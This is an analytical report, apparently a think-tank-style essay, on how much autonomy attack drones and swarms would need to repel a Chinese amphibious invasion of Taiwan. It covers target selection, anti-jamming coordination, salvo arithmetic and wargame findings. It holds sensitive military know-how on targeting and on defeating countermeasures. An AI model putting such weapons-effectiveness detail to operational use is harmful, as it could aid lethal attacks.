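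The main military drawback is that many drones would attack the wrong Chinese ships. Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that a raid by 100 attack drones alone would probably hit only two or three ships. If one ship in five were amphibious and the drones hit ships at random, Taiwan would need to launch about 200 drones for each amphibious ship it hit. With the 90 percent software, it would need about 60. Escorts and militia boats would be on the outside of the formation, so drones that attacked the first vessel they saw would hit even fewer amphibious ships than drones that chose at random. The PLA could put cheap boats there to draw their attacks.

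That is a serious but not fatal weakness in the proposal, because the outer-zone attacks are also meant to use up the escorts' interceptors and disrupt the timetable, and attacks on escorts can do both. Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that 50 Harpoon cruise missiles launched with the 100 drones would hit seven more ships, because the defenders would have to deal with both.

A minimum target length of, say, 60 m would be a sensible compromise in the outer zone. It would spare most fishing boats and avoid wasting drones on most militia boats. The software would only have to estimate length, although corner reflectors could still fool a drone that judged size by radar alone. The limit would not work closer to shore, where landing craft are about as small as fishing boats, but people on the beach could see many of the targets there themselves.

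### Older weapons that find their own targets

Since the 1960s, navies have used missiles that find ships by themselves. A typical radar-guided anti-ship missile flies to a point near the target's predicted position, switches on its radar and attacks a ship it finds there. Taiwan has such missiles, including the Harpoon and its own Hsiung Feng II. The crew usually has a recent report of a particular ship, and the missile flies for only minutes, so the ship has little time to move and the missile searches a small area.

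Anti-ship missiles have hit ships that nobody aimed at. In May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a British naval group near the Falkland Islands. British warships launched clouds of metal strips to confuse the missiles' radar, and the missiles struck the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that Britain had requisitioned. The ship was carrying most of the transport helicopters for the British landing force, so losing it hurt Britain more than losing some warships would have. The strike is probably the best historical argument for attacking any ship in an invasion fleet.

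The best argument against letting a drone choose a ship without a person is an accident in December 1988. During an exercise off Hawaii, a US Navy aircraft fired a Harpoon missile with a dummy warhead at a target vessel. The Indian merchant ship Jagvivek, which had left port before receiving the Navy's warning, strayed into the test area. The missile locked onto it and killed a sailor. This happened in peacetime, with nobody jamming the Navy's radios, and after the Navy had announced the danger zone.

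The US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) can do more of the choosing. The US Navy page *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, from NAVAIR, says that its "semi-autonomous" guidance can use imprecise information to find specific targets, with less help from satellites, data links and scouting aircraft. DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, describes a passive sensor that detects ships' radar signals. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) describes a test that year in which a bomber released a prototype that followed a planned route for about half the distance. The missile then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, uncrewed ship 79 m long and hit it at the intended spot. The test showed that the missile could find a ship, but gave little evidence of whether it could pick out a particular ship among many.

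LRASM shows that choosing among ships does not strictly require live tracking, as the CNAS argument suggests. But according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to build six more LRASM anti-ship missiles*, the US Air Force ordered six for $17.6 million, about $2.9 million each. Taiwan could not afford large numbers of weapons at that price. A cheap drone might have similar recognition software, since copying software costs almost nothing, but it would not have the same sensors.

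Mines are the oldest weapons that attack any ship in a zone. More advanced ones lie on the seabed and react to a ship's magnetism or noise, and some let a set number of ships pass before they explode. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest the same counting mechanism for large underwater drones, to improve the odds of hitting a valuable ship. It would help only if the valuable ships came later, which is likely because a fleet normally sends minesweepers and escorts ahead. But the PLA could vary the order once it suspected such weapons. The drones could also compare a ship's magnetic or acoustic signature with stored ones to skip smaller vessels without a picture.

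Taiwan's Chien Hsiang drone searches for targets by their radar transmissions, as Israel's Harpy has done since the 1990s. It circles until it picks up a radar and then dives at it. Recognizing a target this way is easier than with a camera, because the drone can compare radar pulses with a stored list of patterns and ignore ordinary navigation radars. It would therefore be more useful against escorts than against a ferry, whose navigation radar looks like any other merchant ship's. Ships can defend themselves by switching off their radars, but then they are less able to detect other drones.

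### The V2U and the "Terminator mode" test

Russia's V2U is the best-documented recent drone that reportedly searches for targets without an operator. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said the V2U's key feature was its ability to find and select targets with AI (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kg, flies 40 to 60 km in its standard version and runs an older network from the same family as the one the Croatian team used to find boats.

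The strongest evidence comes from the wreckage of V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports that those from June and July contained modems for the mobile phone network, but those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Nobody could have been steering these later drones or approving their targets. They also carried a powerful Nvidia computer, which a drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would hardly need.

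It is less clear how well the V2U chooses its targets. CSIS cites an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS interprets this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us intercepted in the following two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven. If the drones did choose by themselves, the incident is alarming evidence about what they can recognize, because they had detected civilians before attacking. The CSIS account doesn't give a rate of hits or of mistaken attacks.

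A Ukrainian test from about two years earlier became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that ten quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), also in Small Wars Journal, adds that the drones cut their communications link in what the report called "Terminator mode". The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

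One developer's account of a single test is weak evidence, but it is technically plausible, because drones that attack everything they encounter do not need to tell a soldier from a medic or a farmer. Attacking any ship in a zone simplifies the task in the same way.

These reports seem to conflict with CSIS's June 2026 judgment that nobody had fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but the disagreement is mostly about definitions. The June analysis also says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, and Kateryna Bondar worked on both it and the April study. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a person gives the drone only a goal and the drone works out everything else, including its route. The V2U appears to do less, since people plan its mission and it picks a target along the way. The April study calls this "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive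 autonomy.

If the accounts are right, the V2U would still be an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because it chooses its own targets. An outer-zone drone over the strait would need no more autonomy than the V2U, because people would plan its route and draw its kill box before launch. Its task would be easier in some ways, since a ship on open water is larger and stands out more than a truck under trees.

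## Controlling many drones at once

A drone that can navigate, home in on a target and recognize ships by itself may still need people to launch it and decide what it attacks. CSIS counts three to six people for one FPV strike in Ukraine. At that rate, 100 simultaneous flights would need 300 to 600 people. That is probably too high, because one engineer can prepare several drones and one commander can approve several attacks. But CSIS's count includes a pilot for every drone, so 100 flights would still need 100 pilots.

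The US and Taiwan are both buying far more than 100 drones. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a single competition, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. With one pilot per drone, flying 1 percent of them at once would take 600 pilots. Planners can reduce that number in three ways.

| | Preprogrammed mass launch | One operator supervising many drones | Swarm |
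|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides up the targets | Planners, before launch | The operator, during the flight | The drones, during the flight |
| Links needed in flight | None | Operator to drones | Drone to drone |
| Main weakness | The plan goes out of date when the targets move | The operator falls behind or loses the link | Drones that lose touch may attack the same target |

In a drone light show, many aircraft launch together and each follows its own preprogrammed path. Russia does much the same with most of its long-range attack drones. It launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, by CSIS's count, or about 170 a day. Preprogrammed paths work against power stations and other fixed targets, but landing craft move, so operators or software must divide them among the drones during the attack.

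### Twenty drones and twenty landing craft

Suppose 20 drones attack a wave of 20 landing craft, and each drone picks a craft at random without knowing what the others have picked. Any one craft has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping a given drone's choice, and a (19/20)²⁰ chance, about 36 percent, of escaping all of them. The average number of craft that at least one drone picks is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8

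If 20 drones each chose a target at random among 20 landing craft, about seven craft would reach the beach without being attacked, while others would attract two or three drones. If each drone were assigned a different craft, the same 20 drones would attack all 20. With random choice, it would take 59 drones to attack an average of 19 craft.

How drones are assigned to targets matters even when there are plenty of them. If it takes five hits to stop a craft and every drone hits, 100 drones divided evenly would stop all 20 craft. If each drone chose its target at random, they would stop about 11 and waste many hits on craft that had already stopped. Real drones without coordination might do worse than random, because many would pick the same nearest or largest craft.

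Drones can divide targets among themselves with an auction, a standard method for sharing tasks between robots. The table gives an example, showing how many seconds each of three drones would need to reach each of three craft.

| | Craft A | Craft B | Craft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Drone 2 | 45 | 80 | 100 |
| Drone 3 | 70 | 60 | 75 |

If each drone attacked the nearest craft, drones 1 and 2 would both attack A, drone 3 would attack B, and C would get through. In the auction, each drone sends the others the times it would take to reach A, B and C, which serve as its bids. The lowest of the nine bids is drone 1's 40 seconds for A, so drone 1 gets A, and all three drones cross drone 1 and A off their lists. The lowest remaining bid is drone 3's 60 seconds for B, so drone 3 gets B. That leaves drone 2 with C, which is 100 seconds away. The drones don't need an auctioneer,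 because each one applies the same rule to the same nine bids and gets the same answer. If drone 3 is shot down and stops transmitting, the other two can run the auction again.

This simple auction doesn't always find the best division. Sending drone 1 to B, drone 2 to A and drone 3 to C would take 170 seconds of flying in total instead of 200, and the last drone would arrive after 75 seconds instead of 100. A small computer can find the best division for 20 drones in a fraction of a second if it has all the bids.

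Twenty drones bidding on 20 craft produce 400 numbers, roughly a kilobyte, which is far less data than a second of video. It is harder to ensure that "craft A" is the same vessel on every drone's map. If each drone's estimate of its own position is off by 2 km, a likely error in the middle zone, the craft at a given spot on one drone's map may not be the craft at that spot on another's. The drones would first have to line up their maps, for example by matching the pattern of craft across the whole wave, which gets difficult when each camera sees only part of it.

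Under US policy, a swarm of this kind still counts as semi-autonomous if a person has selected the wave as a group of targets and the drones only divide those targets among themselves.

### When the drones lose touch with each other

The PLA would also try to jam the links between drones. Those links are harder to jam than the one to shore because the drones are closer to each other than to the shore. In the earlier example, jamming at a drone 3 km from the jamming ship was 1,000 times stronger than commands from the beach. A message from another drone 1 km away, sent at the same power as those commands, would be about as strong as the jamming. But small drones usually have weaker transmitters, and drones that attack from several directions, as the CNAS plan proposes, may be many kilometers apart.

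Jamming might therefore split a swarm into groups that can no longer communicate with each other. The next table shows how this would affect the 20 drones if each group divided its drones perfectly among randomly chosen craft.

| Drones that can hear each other | Craft reached, on average |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 20 |
| Two groups of 10 | 15 |
| Four groups of 5 | 13.7 |
| None | 12.8 |

Most of the benefit of coordination disappears when the drones first split into two groups of ten. If both groups started with the nearest craft instead of choosing targets at random, they could attack the same ten, which is worse than having no coordination.

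Planners can prevent some of this by assigning sectors before launch. If each half of the wave contains ten craft, and one group of ten drones has orders to attack only the northern half and the other only the southern half, the two groups can reach all 20 craft without communicating. Submarine crews in the Second World War did something similar when they fired several torpedoes at slightly different angles.

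Giving each drone its own sector works less well. If 20 craft were scattered at random over 20 sectors, about seven sectors would be empty, so the drones would again reach only about 13 craft. Lanes through a minefield would help by making the craft's positions more regular. But a sector has to be wider than the drone's navigation error, so a drone with a 2 km error can't keep to a strip a few hundred meters wide. In the middle zone, a few large sectors with several drones in each make more sense.

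Fixed timing lets drones attack together without communicating. Even a cheap quartz clock drifts by less than a tenth of a second in an hour, but unexpected wind can cause much larger errors. A headwind 2 m/s stronger than expected delays a drone flying at 180 km/h by about half a minute over 40 km. A tailwind has roughly the opposite effect, so drones meant to arrive together from different directions might arrive over the course of a minute. That gives the ships' gunners more time, though still much less than if the drones came one by one.

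How much the defenders need a true swarm depends on the zone. On the beach and over the last 5 km, the pilots are on shore, where cables can connect their computers, so software there can assign targets instead of the drones doing it themselves. Ukraine already has a shared system, Delta, that combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps keep drones out of each other's way. According to CSIS, Ukraine uses around 400 types of drone, which would be unmanageable without such a system.

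In the outer zone, where the drones would attack any ship they met, assigning the drones large sectors and fixed arrival times might be enough. A swarm would be most useful in the middle zone, where many small craft would be moving at once and the link to shore might fail before the drones reached the craft.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for controlling drone fleets, describes an estimate based on two times:

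fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone keeps working usefully after a person has dealt with it, and interaction time is how long the person spends dealing with it. If a drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can handle about 20 drones. More onboard autonomy raises this number, called the fan-out, by lengthening the activity time.

The formula works best when the drones need attention at different moments, but drones in a salvo all need it at once. Suppose 20 drones fly themselves toward the ships, and an operator takes 20 seconds to find and mark a ship in each drone's picture. If the ships are clearly visible only during the last minute before the link fails, one operator can mark targets for three drones, so the salvo needs seven operators, compared with 20 if each drone had its own pilot. One operator could handle all 20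 drones if they arrived 20 seconds apart, but then the ships could shoot at them one at a time.

The most thorough field experiment on how many operators a swarm needs took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last exercise of OFFSET, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop swarms for infantry fighting in cities. Researchers measured the workload of one commander directing small aircraft and ground robots through a mock town. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes from the experiment that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

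The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander usually gave orders by choosing a task, such as inspecting a building. A central computer then picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. The team had prepared plans before each mission, so the commander could set dozens of vehicles moving with a few commands.

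Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every few seconds from heart rate, breathing, speech and noise. Only 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates were above their threshold for overload. The figure is rough, because they couldn't track the commander's eyes inside the headset and used a model to estimate visual workload instead. Overload was also more common in some busy periods. When visitors came to watch and the commander hurried to get every vehicle moving, 16 percent of the estimates over 35 minutes showed overload.

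The longest overload lasted just over four minutes and came while the commander was struggling with a failing communications network. The number of vehicles had little to do with it, as the commander was handling only 30 simulated vehicles at the time. The network trouble kept nearly all the real vehicles on the ground for an hour and a half. When the aircraft took off in gusts of 45 km/h, some of the older models fell out of the sky. Winter winds in the Taiwan Strait are often that strong.

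The experiment is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 vehicles when the links work, but it is weak evidence about combat at sea. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and helped develop the system. The vehicles recognized enemies and civilians by printed codes designed for cameras to read easily. They also relied on a mobile phone network and one central computer, and nobody was jamming them. Other people acted as safety spotters and changed the aircraft's batteries, though one-way attack drones would not need new batteries.

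DARPA's earlier CODE program also tested supervision without reliable links. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, describes one commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Those conditions are much closer to those expected in the strait, but the commander supervised far fewer than 100 aircraft.

Sudden changes in the number of drones can also make supervision harder. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its color. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Compared with no change, accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more drones and slightly higher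 after a decrease of that size.

An operator may therefore have more trouble when a second salvo joins the first than when the PLA shoots down half the drones. Hunt and colleagues caution that software can do most of this monitoring, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The viewers were also members of the public with a few minutes of training.

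### What flew and what was simulated

Claims about swarm size often combine real and simulated vehicles, and include vehicles that were present but not moving. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a figure of more than 300 platforms across the two competing teams, working alongside simulated vehicles. Adams and colleagues describe a joint session on the last day of their tests in which their team had 140 real vehicles in place and added 50 simulated ones. Two commanders shared the work and sent out 110 of the 190.

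An earlier US trial had fewer vehicles, but all of them flew. In October 2016, three Navy fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones, each small enough to hold in one hand, over a test range in California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions together and flew in formation. They carried no weapons and did not have to search for a fleet. A more recent DARPA test, described in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, was closer to combat because its ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, but it used only four.

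Taiwan is at an earlier stage. On 26 October 2026, its Ocean Affairs Council, which oversees the coast guard, announced that a team at National Cheng Kung University had simulated 20 aircraft flying in two groups. The simulation covered three fixed-wing drones that take off vertically: the JUMP-20, V-BAT and Flexrotor. The software uses reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation) to divide tasks among the aircraft and plan their routes. Within a formation, some aircraft follow a leader.

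The design calls for at least 100 feet (30 m) of vertical spacing between aircraft, according to 報新聞's *海委會補助成大研發無人機群飛系統 完成20架同步模擬* (2026). Twenty aircraft stacked that way would take up nearly 600 m of height. That is fine for a patrol, but attack drones hiding from radar below 30 m would have to be spaced horizontally. The next steps are to test the aircraft's real electronics connected to the simulation, then work on prototypes, then fly over the sea. The council gave no timetable for these steps, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Funds AI Coordination Research for Maritime Patrol Drones* (2026), and reported no measured gain in patrol coverage.

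Smaller groups of drones have already operated in Taiwan. Liao (2026) reports in *NCSIST and Shield AI complete autonomous drone mission* that three Taiwanese drones searched an area together in August 2026, and Focus Taiwan reported a coordinated demonstration with drone boats a week earlier.

| Trial | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 aircraft | None |
| OFFSET, both teams, 2021 | More than 300 in the air and on the ground, not all moving at once | Some |
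| OFFSET, one commander, main days | 81 to 93 | 30 to 125 |
| DARPA ground vehicles | 4 | Threats only |
| Taiwanese cooperative search, August 2026 | 3 aircraft | None reported |
| National Cheng Kung University, October 2026 | None | 20 aircraft |

None of these trials involved dozens of real drones dividing moving ships among themselves as targets while being jammed, which a swarm in the middle zone would have to do.

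### The American programs

The Pentagon launched Replicator in August 2023 to field large numbers of uncrewed systems by August 2025, Army Technology reports. In November 2024, Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts to build prototypes of software meant to automate the coordination of "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed vehicles, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024). The Pentagon picked four other companies to build networks that would keep the vehicles connected, Breaking Defense reported.

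Replicator missed the Pentagon's target of thousands of drones. Press reports in 2025 put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. Reuters reported that during a Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The Starlink outage that left two dozen Navy boats adrift came soon afterward. Such failures are normal in testing, but these involved basic abilities that any swarm would depend on, such as avoiding collisions and staying in contact.

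Demonstrations can also make software look more capable than it is. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes an Anduril demonstration that followed a tight script. Drones over the strait would normally lose contact with each other, but when asked what would happen if the drones in the demonstration did, Anduril said every such possibility would need further software development.

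The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) replaced Replicator in late 2025. Defense One (2026) calls it "essentially a re-branding", but according to CSIS, the group started with $225 million and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion.

In January 2026, the Navy, DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, opened a $100 million competition for software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of drones. The software should turn a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for the drones, according to DIU (2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led DAWG, told Defense One that people should command drones in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

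A short order is much easier to protect from jamming than a video feed. But a mistake in translating the order into commands for the drones could send a whole salvo to the wrong place, while a pilot's mistake usually wastes one drone. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) tested a civilian system of this kind, in which an operator types one sentence and the drones search for incidents such as a house fire. All 255 test missions were simulated, with at most five drones and no human operators.

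OpenAI joined two of the companies competing for the Pentagon's prize. Its technology would only translate spoken commands, not operate the swarm or choose targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, even though its proposal had been successful, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). On 19 November, the Pentagon announced that the program had advanced and said it would publish the results when the competition ended (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). Until then, outsiders can't judge how many vehicles one person managed or what happened when links failed.

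The Pentagon is also reorganizing how it manages drones. In July, Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a target date of 1 October 2027 for establishing it. The command needs legislation from Congress, and a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

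CSIS points out that each American manufacturer sells control software for its own drones, so a unit with several makes may need several systems that don't work together. Taiwan could have the same trouble if it buys from many suppliers. A single new command could help by choosing common software and training operators on it, but this would take time, and US intelligence officials have said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027.

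## What wargames and expert workshops concluded

Nobody has flown dozens of drones against a fleet that moves, jams and shoots back. Most published estimates of the autonomy needed for such a fight therefore come from paper exercises, in which officers, engineers and analysts plan the war and note where their plans fail. Participants largely agree that the drones would have to work without a dependable control link. They disagree about how much more autonomy the drones would need, and whether they would still be cheap enough to use in large numbers.

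### A menu of autonomy levels

In July 2022 the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank near Washington, brought together more than 40 operators, engineers and scientists from the US Air Force, the Defense Department and industry for three days. Three teams each planned a bomber raid during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan (Lee and Gunzinger 2022, *The Next Frontier*). Their targets were a group of Chinese warships about 280 km northeast of the strait, mobile missile launchers in southeastern China, and a bomber base farther inland. In the scenario, China opened the war with missile salvos against Taiwan and US air bases and soon began jamming communications and satellite navigation.

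Each team first planned its raid with the aircraft the Air Force expected to have, then designed drones to fill the gaps. All three initial plans lacked a good way to find and track moving targets. The experts doubted that surveillance aircraft would survive or that satellites could keep a moving ship or launcher in view. Without drones, the bombers would have had to search with their own radars, which could reveal their position.

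The organizers also let the teams choose from several levels of autonomy. At the low end, a drone recognizes a target and alerts a person, as Caitlin Lee explained in Breaking Defense's *For UAS to operate in contested airspace, autonomy is key*. The table shows the higher levels, at which a drone can work without a link to its operator, and how many of the teams' nine designs used each.

| Level | What the drone does | Designs |
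|---|---|---|
| 4, platform resiliency | Continues its mission with a limited set of trusted behaviors after losing its link and GPS | 2 |
| 5A, individual autonomy | Carries out a task alone after people deliberately cut it loose | 1 |
| 5B, collaborative autonomy | Does the same with other drones, over a link between them | 6 |

The drone that would attack the warships was one of the two at level 4. The team wanted 20 of them, each with two LRASM missiles and no sensor of its own. It needed less autonomy, presumably because other drones would find the fleet and the missiles could search for a ship themselves. A cheap one-way attack drone has to both find the ship and hit it on its own.

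The experts wanted high autonomy to cut radio traffic, let a few people control many drones and speed up decisions. But six of their nine designs still needed links between drones, and Lee and Gunzinger warn in their slides that spreading sensors and weapons over several aircraft makes good communications more important. The experts were also not confident that the AI they wanted existed. A level 5 drone was supposed to understand the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may attack. Similar doubts persist, at least about autonomous swarms, which Ukrainian officials consider unlikely soon because of software and hardware problems, according to the London think tank IISS (2026).

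The teams may have chosen so much autonomy partly because it added little to a drone's estimated price in the exercise. The organizers based each estimate on the drone's range, payload, speed and equipment, and the experts could not agree on what the AI would cost. When the teams had to cut costs on the third day, they could save money by choosing a smaller drone or a simpler radar, but probably not by reducing the drone's autonomy.

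The reported benefits are also weak evidence. According to Aviation Week's *The Weekly Debrief*, the team hunting missile launchers decided that 274 drones would reduce the number of B-21 bombers it needed from ten to three. But the people who designed the drones also judged how much they helped, and the published method has no step in which an opponent responds.

The Mitchell Institute is an affiliate of the Air & Space Forces Association, and its *Research Report Release* (2022) lists executives from two drone makers, General Atomics and Kratos, as speakers at the launch. The report recommends a larger Air Force budget. These interests are a reason to be skeptical of how many drones the teams wanted, but they make the doubts about AI more credible, because a group with many industry members had little to gain by raising such doubts.

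### What a wargame takes for granted

The CNAS study *Swarms over the Strait* proposed a more modest role for autonomy. It combined data on drone sales since 1995, case studies of recent wars and a tabletop exercise in which players looked for new ways to use drones in a US-China war over Taiwan. CNAS recommended "relatively simple autonomy" for American one-way drones that attack ships, and terminal guidance for Taiwan's FPV drones. It expected people to pilot or closely supervise most other American drones, and wanted the Pentagon to train many more pilots.

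The two studies differ mainly because they gave the drones different jobs. The Mitchell teams sent drones deep into defended airspace, in some cases to find a particular kind of launcher, and even their cheapest design cost about $1.7 million. CNAS wanted drones cheap enough to buy in the numbers needed to overwhelm a fleet's defenses. When many drones attack the same fleet, each one can make more mistakes without causing the attack to fail.

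The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes more dramatic results from US Air Force games, in which swarms of fairly cheap, highly autonomous drones were decisive in defending the island. Such games are good at showing which abilities planners lack, because plans fail without them, as the Mitchell teams' plans did when the teams could not track moving targets. They can't show whether the software would work in combat, because the rules set in advance how often a drone finds its target. If those rules are generous, the drones will do well however many times the game is played.

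In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, held a two-day wargame on long-range underwater drones with former US officials, scholars and industry experts. *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), its report on the game, draws cautious conclusions and calls for more modeling, technical experiments and live exercises.

### What Hellscape asks of each drone

The 2026 Hellscape report is a proposal rather than the result of a wargame, and Pettyjohn and Campbell say that Taiwan should test and refine the concept. They adapted a four-ring defense that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published in 2009, and they visited Taiwan with help from DSET, a Taiwanese research institute. CNAS paid for the report from general funds. The table lists the autonomy that Pettyjohn and Campbell want in each zone.

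| Zone | Drone | Autonomy requested |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | Long-range attack drones | Navigate alone, attack any ship their sensors find |
| Outer | Drone boats | Follow planned routes, find and attack targets inside kill boxes |
| Outer | Underwater drones | Navigate simply, count passing ships or match their magnetic or acoustic signatures |
| Middle | Minelaying multirotors | Follow programmed routes |
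| Middle | Circling surface-to-air missiles | Search an area for aircraft with optical sensors |
| Middle | Medium-range attack drones | None stated |
| Last 5 km and beach | FPV drones | Finish an attack on a target the pilot has marked |

Most of these requirements are modest, and none involves drones dividing targets among themselves. The biggest omission is in the middle zone. Pettyjohn and Campbell do not say what the medium-range drones there should do if they lose contact with their pilots on the way, or how a salvo of 20 would avoid attacking the same few landing craft.

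Two endnotes also cast doubt on the main text's use of cheap Ukrainian pixel lock as a model for the last 5 km. According to one, pixel lock may be enough there, but Taiwan may need new methods because more sophisticated guidance uses terrain to orient the drone. Developers would probably have to train such software on artificial images. According to the other, which covers the outer zone, the camera guidance common in Ukraine is unlikely to work at sea. Drones in that zone would also need a small radar that homes in on any ship.

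That is probably too pessimistic about cameras in clear weather, when a ship stands out well against water. But a drone that has to find its own target in any conditions would benefit from radar, though adding one would make it more expensive.

### How many ships a salvo would stop

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles would damage about ten ships if the missiles flew without GPS or target updates. Their calculation, given in an endnote, multiplies the number of weapons by four probabilities, all of which they assumed.

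| Step | 100 drones | 50 Harpoons |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon works | 50%, leaving 50 | 90%, leaving 45 |
| It gets through the defenses and hits | 50%, leaving 25 | 50%, leaving 22.5 |
| It hits a new ship, not one already hit | 50%, leaving 12.5 | 50%, leaving 11.3 |
| It disables or sinks the ship | 20%, leaving 2.5 | 70%, leaving 7.9 |

According to the main text, the drones alone would "hit" two or three ships. By the endnote's figures, they would hit 12 or 13, disabling two or three and damaging the rest. The earlier estimate of about 200 drones per amphibious ship is therefore the number needed to disable one.

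The estimate adds the separate results for drones and missiles, so it leaves out any benefit from firing them together. In this calculation, 50 Harpoons disable 7.9 ships with or without the drones. If the drones used up interceptors that would otherwise have stopped missiles, the combined raid would disable more ships than estimated.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot because the calculation multiplies them together. If each of the three 50 percent figures could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent, and the 20 percent figure anywhere from 10 to 30, then 100 drones might disable as few as 0.3 ships or as many as 10. The estimate is useful for comparing weapons but poor for forecasting a battle.

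The calculation also doesn't include a separate probability that a drone finds a ship. If half of the working drones found nothing, the drones would disable 1.25 ships instead of 2.5. If the links between drones survived and software kept them from attacking ships that others had already hit, 100 drones would disable roughly five ships, the same number as 200 uncoordinated drones.

### Would the drones still be cheap?

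The Diplomat's objection, that satellite links and autonomous guidance would make drones too expensive to use in large numbers, applies only partly to Hellscape. Outer-zone drones that attack any ship they meet need guidance but no satellite link. If the endnote is right about radar, that guidance will cost much more than the $50 to $100 that Ukrainian camera modules add.

The salvo estimate gives a rough limit on how much a drone could cost. Pettyjohn and Campbell put the price of a Harpoon at about $1.4 million, so 50 of them cost $70 million, or about $9 million for each ship they disable. At 2.5 ships per 100 drones, disabling one ship takes 40 drones, so drones are cheaper if each costs less than about $220,000. If half of the working drones failed to find a ship, the limit would fall to about $110,000. That should be enough for a simple radar, but not for many of an expensive missile's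 features.

The Diplomat makes a stronger case when it argues that missiles still matter most at sea. It notes that cruise missile strikes on ports destroyed about half of the major Russian vessels that Ukraine put out of action, and that two anti-ship missiles sank the flagship Moskva. The CNAS estimate fits this view, since Harpoons are a third of the weapons in the raid but account for three quarters of the disabled ships. Pettyjohn and Campbell would probably agree, because they want drones to add to Taiwan's limited stock of missiles rather than replace it.

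### Would Taiwan's forces adopt the plan?

Wes Hutto, who teaches at a US Air Force school, raises a different objection in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Hutto calls Hellscape "creative and brilliant" as an operation and does not question whether the drones' software would work, but has doubts about Taiwan. Hutto argues that Taiwan's armed forces buy fighters and warships partly to show that Taiwan is a sovereign state, and would be reluctant to give them up for drones. Its political parties disagree about how serious the Chinese threat is, and voters who remember martial law may not accept the militarized society that the plan could require. Hutto concludes that Taiwan still needs a firm American commitment.

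Pettyjohn and Campbell partly agree, describing Taiwan's military as conservative, short of personnel and poorly trained. They recommend spending more on Taiwanese drones and holding regular "Drone Labs", where career soldiers, conscripts and engineers would try out tactics together. The government's plan to buy more than 200,000 aerial drones suggests more willingness to change than Hutto allows, though buying drones is easier than training crews. If training lagged, the drones would need more autonomy because fewer people could fly them well.

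### Would better defenses require full autonomy?

*The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that better defenses against drones make fully autonomous weapons more urgent. It says that jamming and spoofing have made drones in Ukraine less effective since late summer 2024, and predicts that China will defend itself with jammers, guns and lasers.

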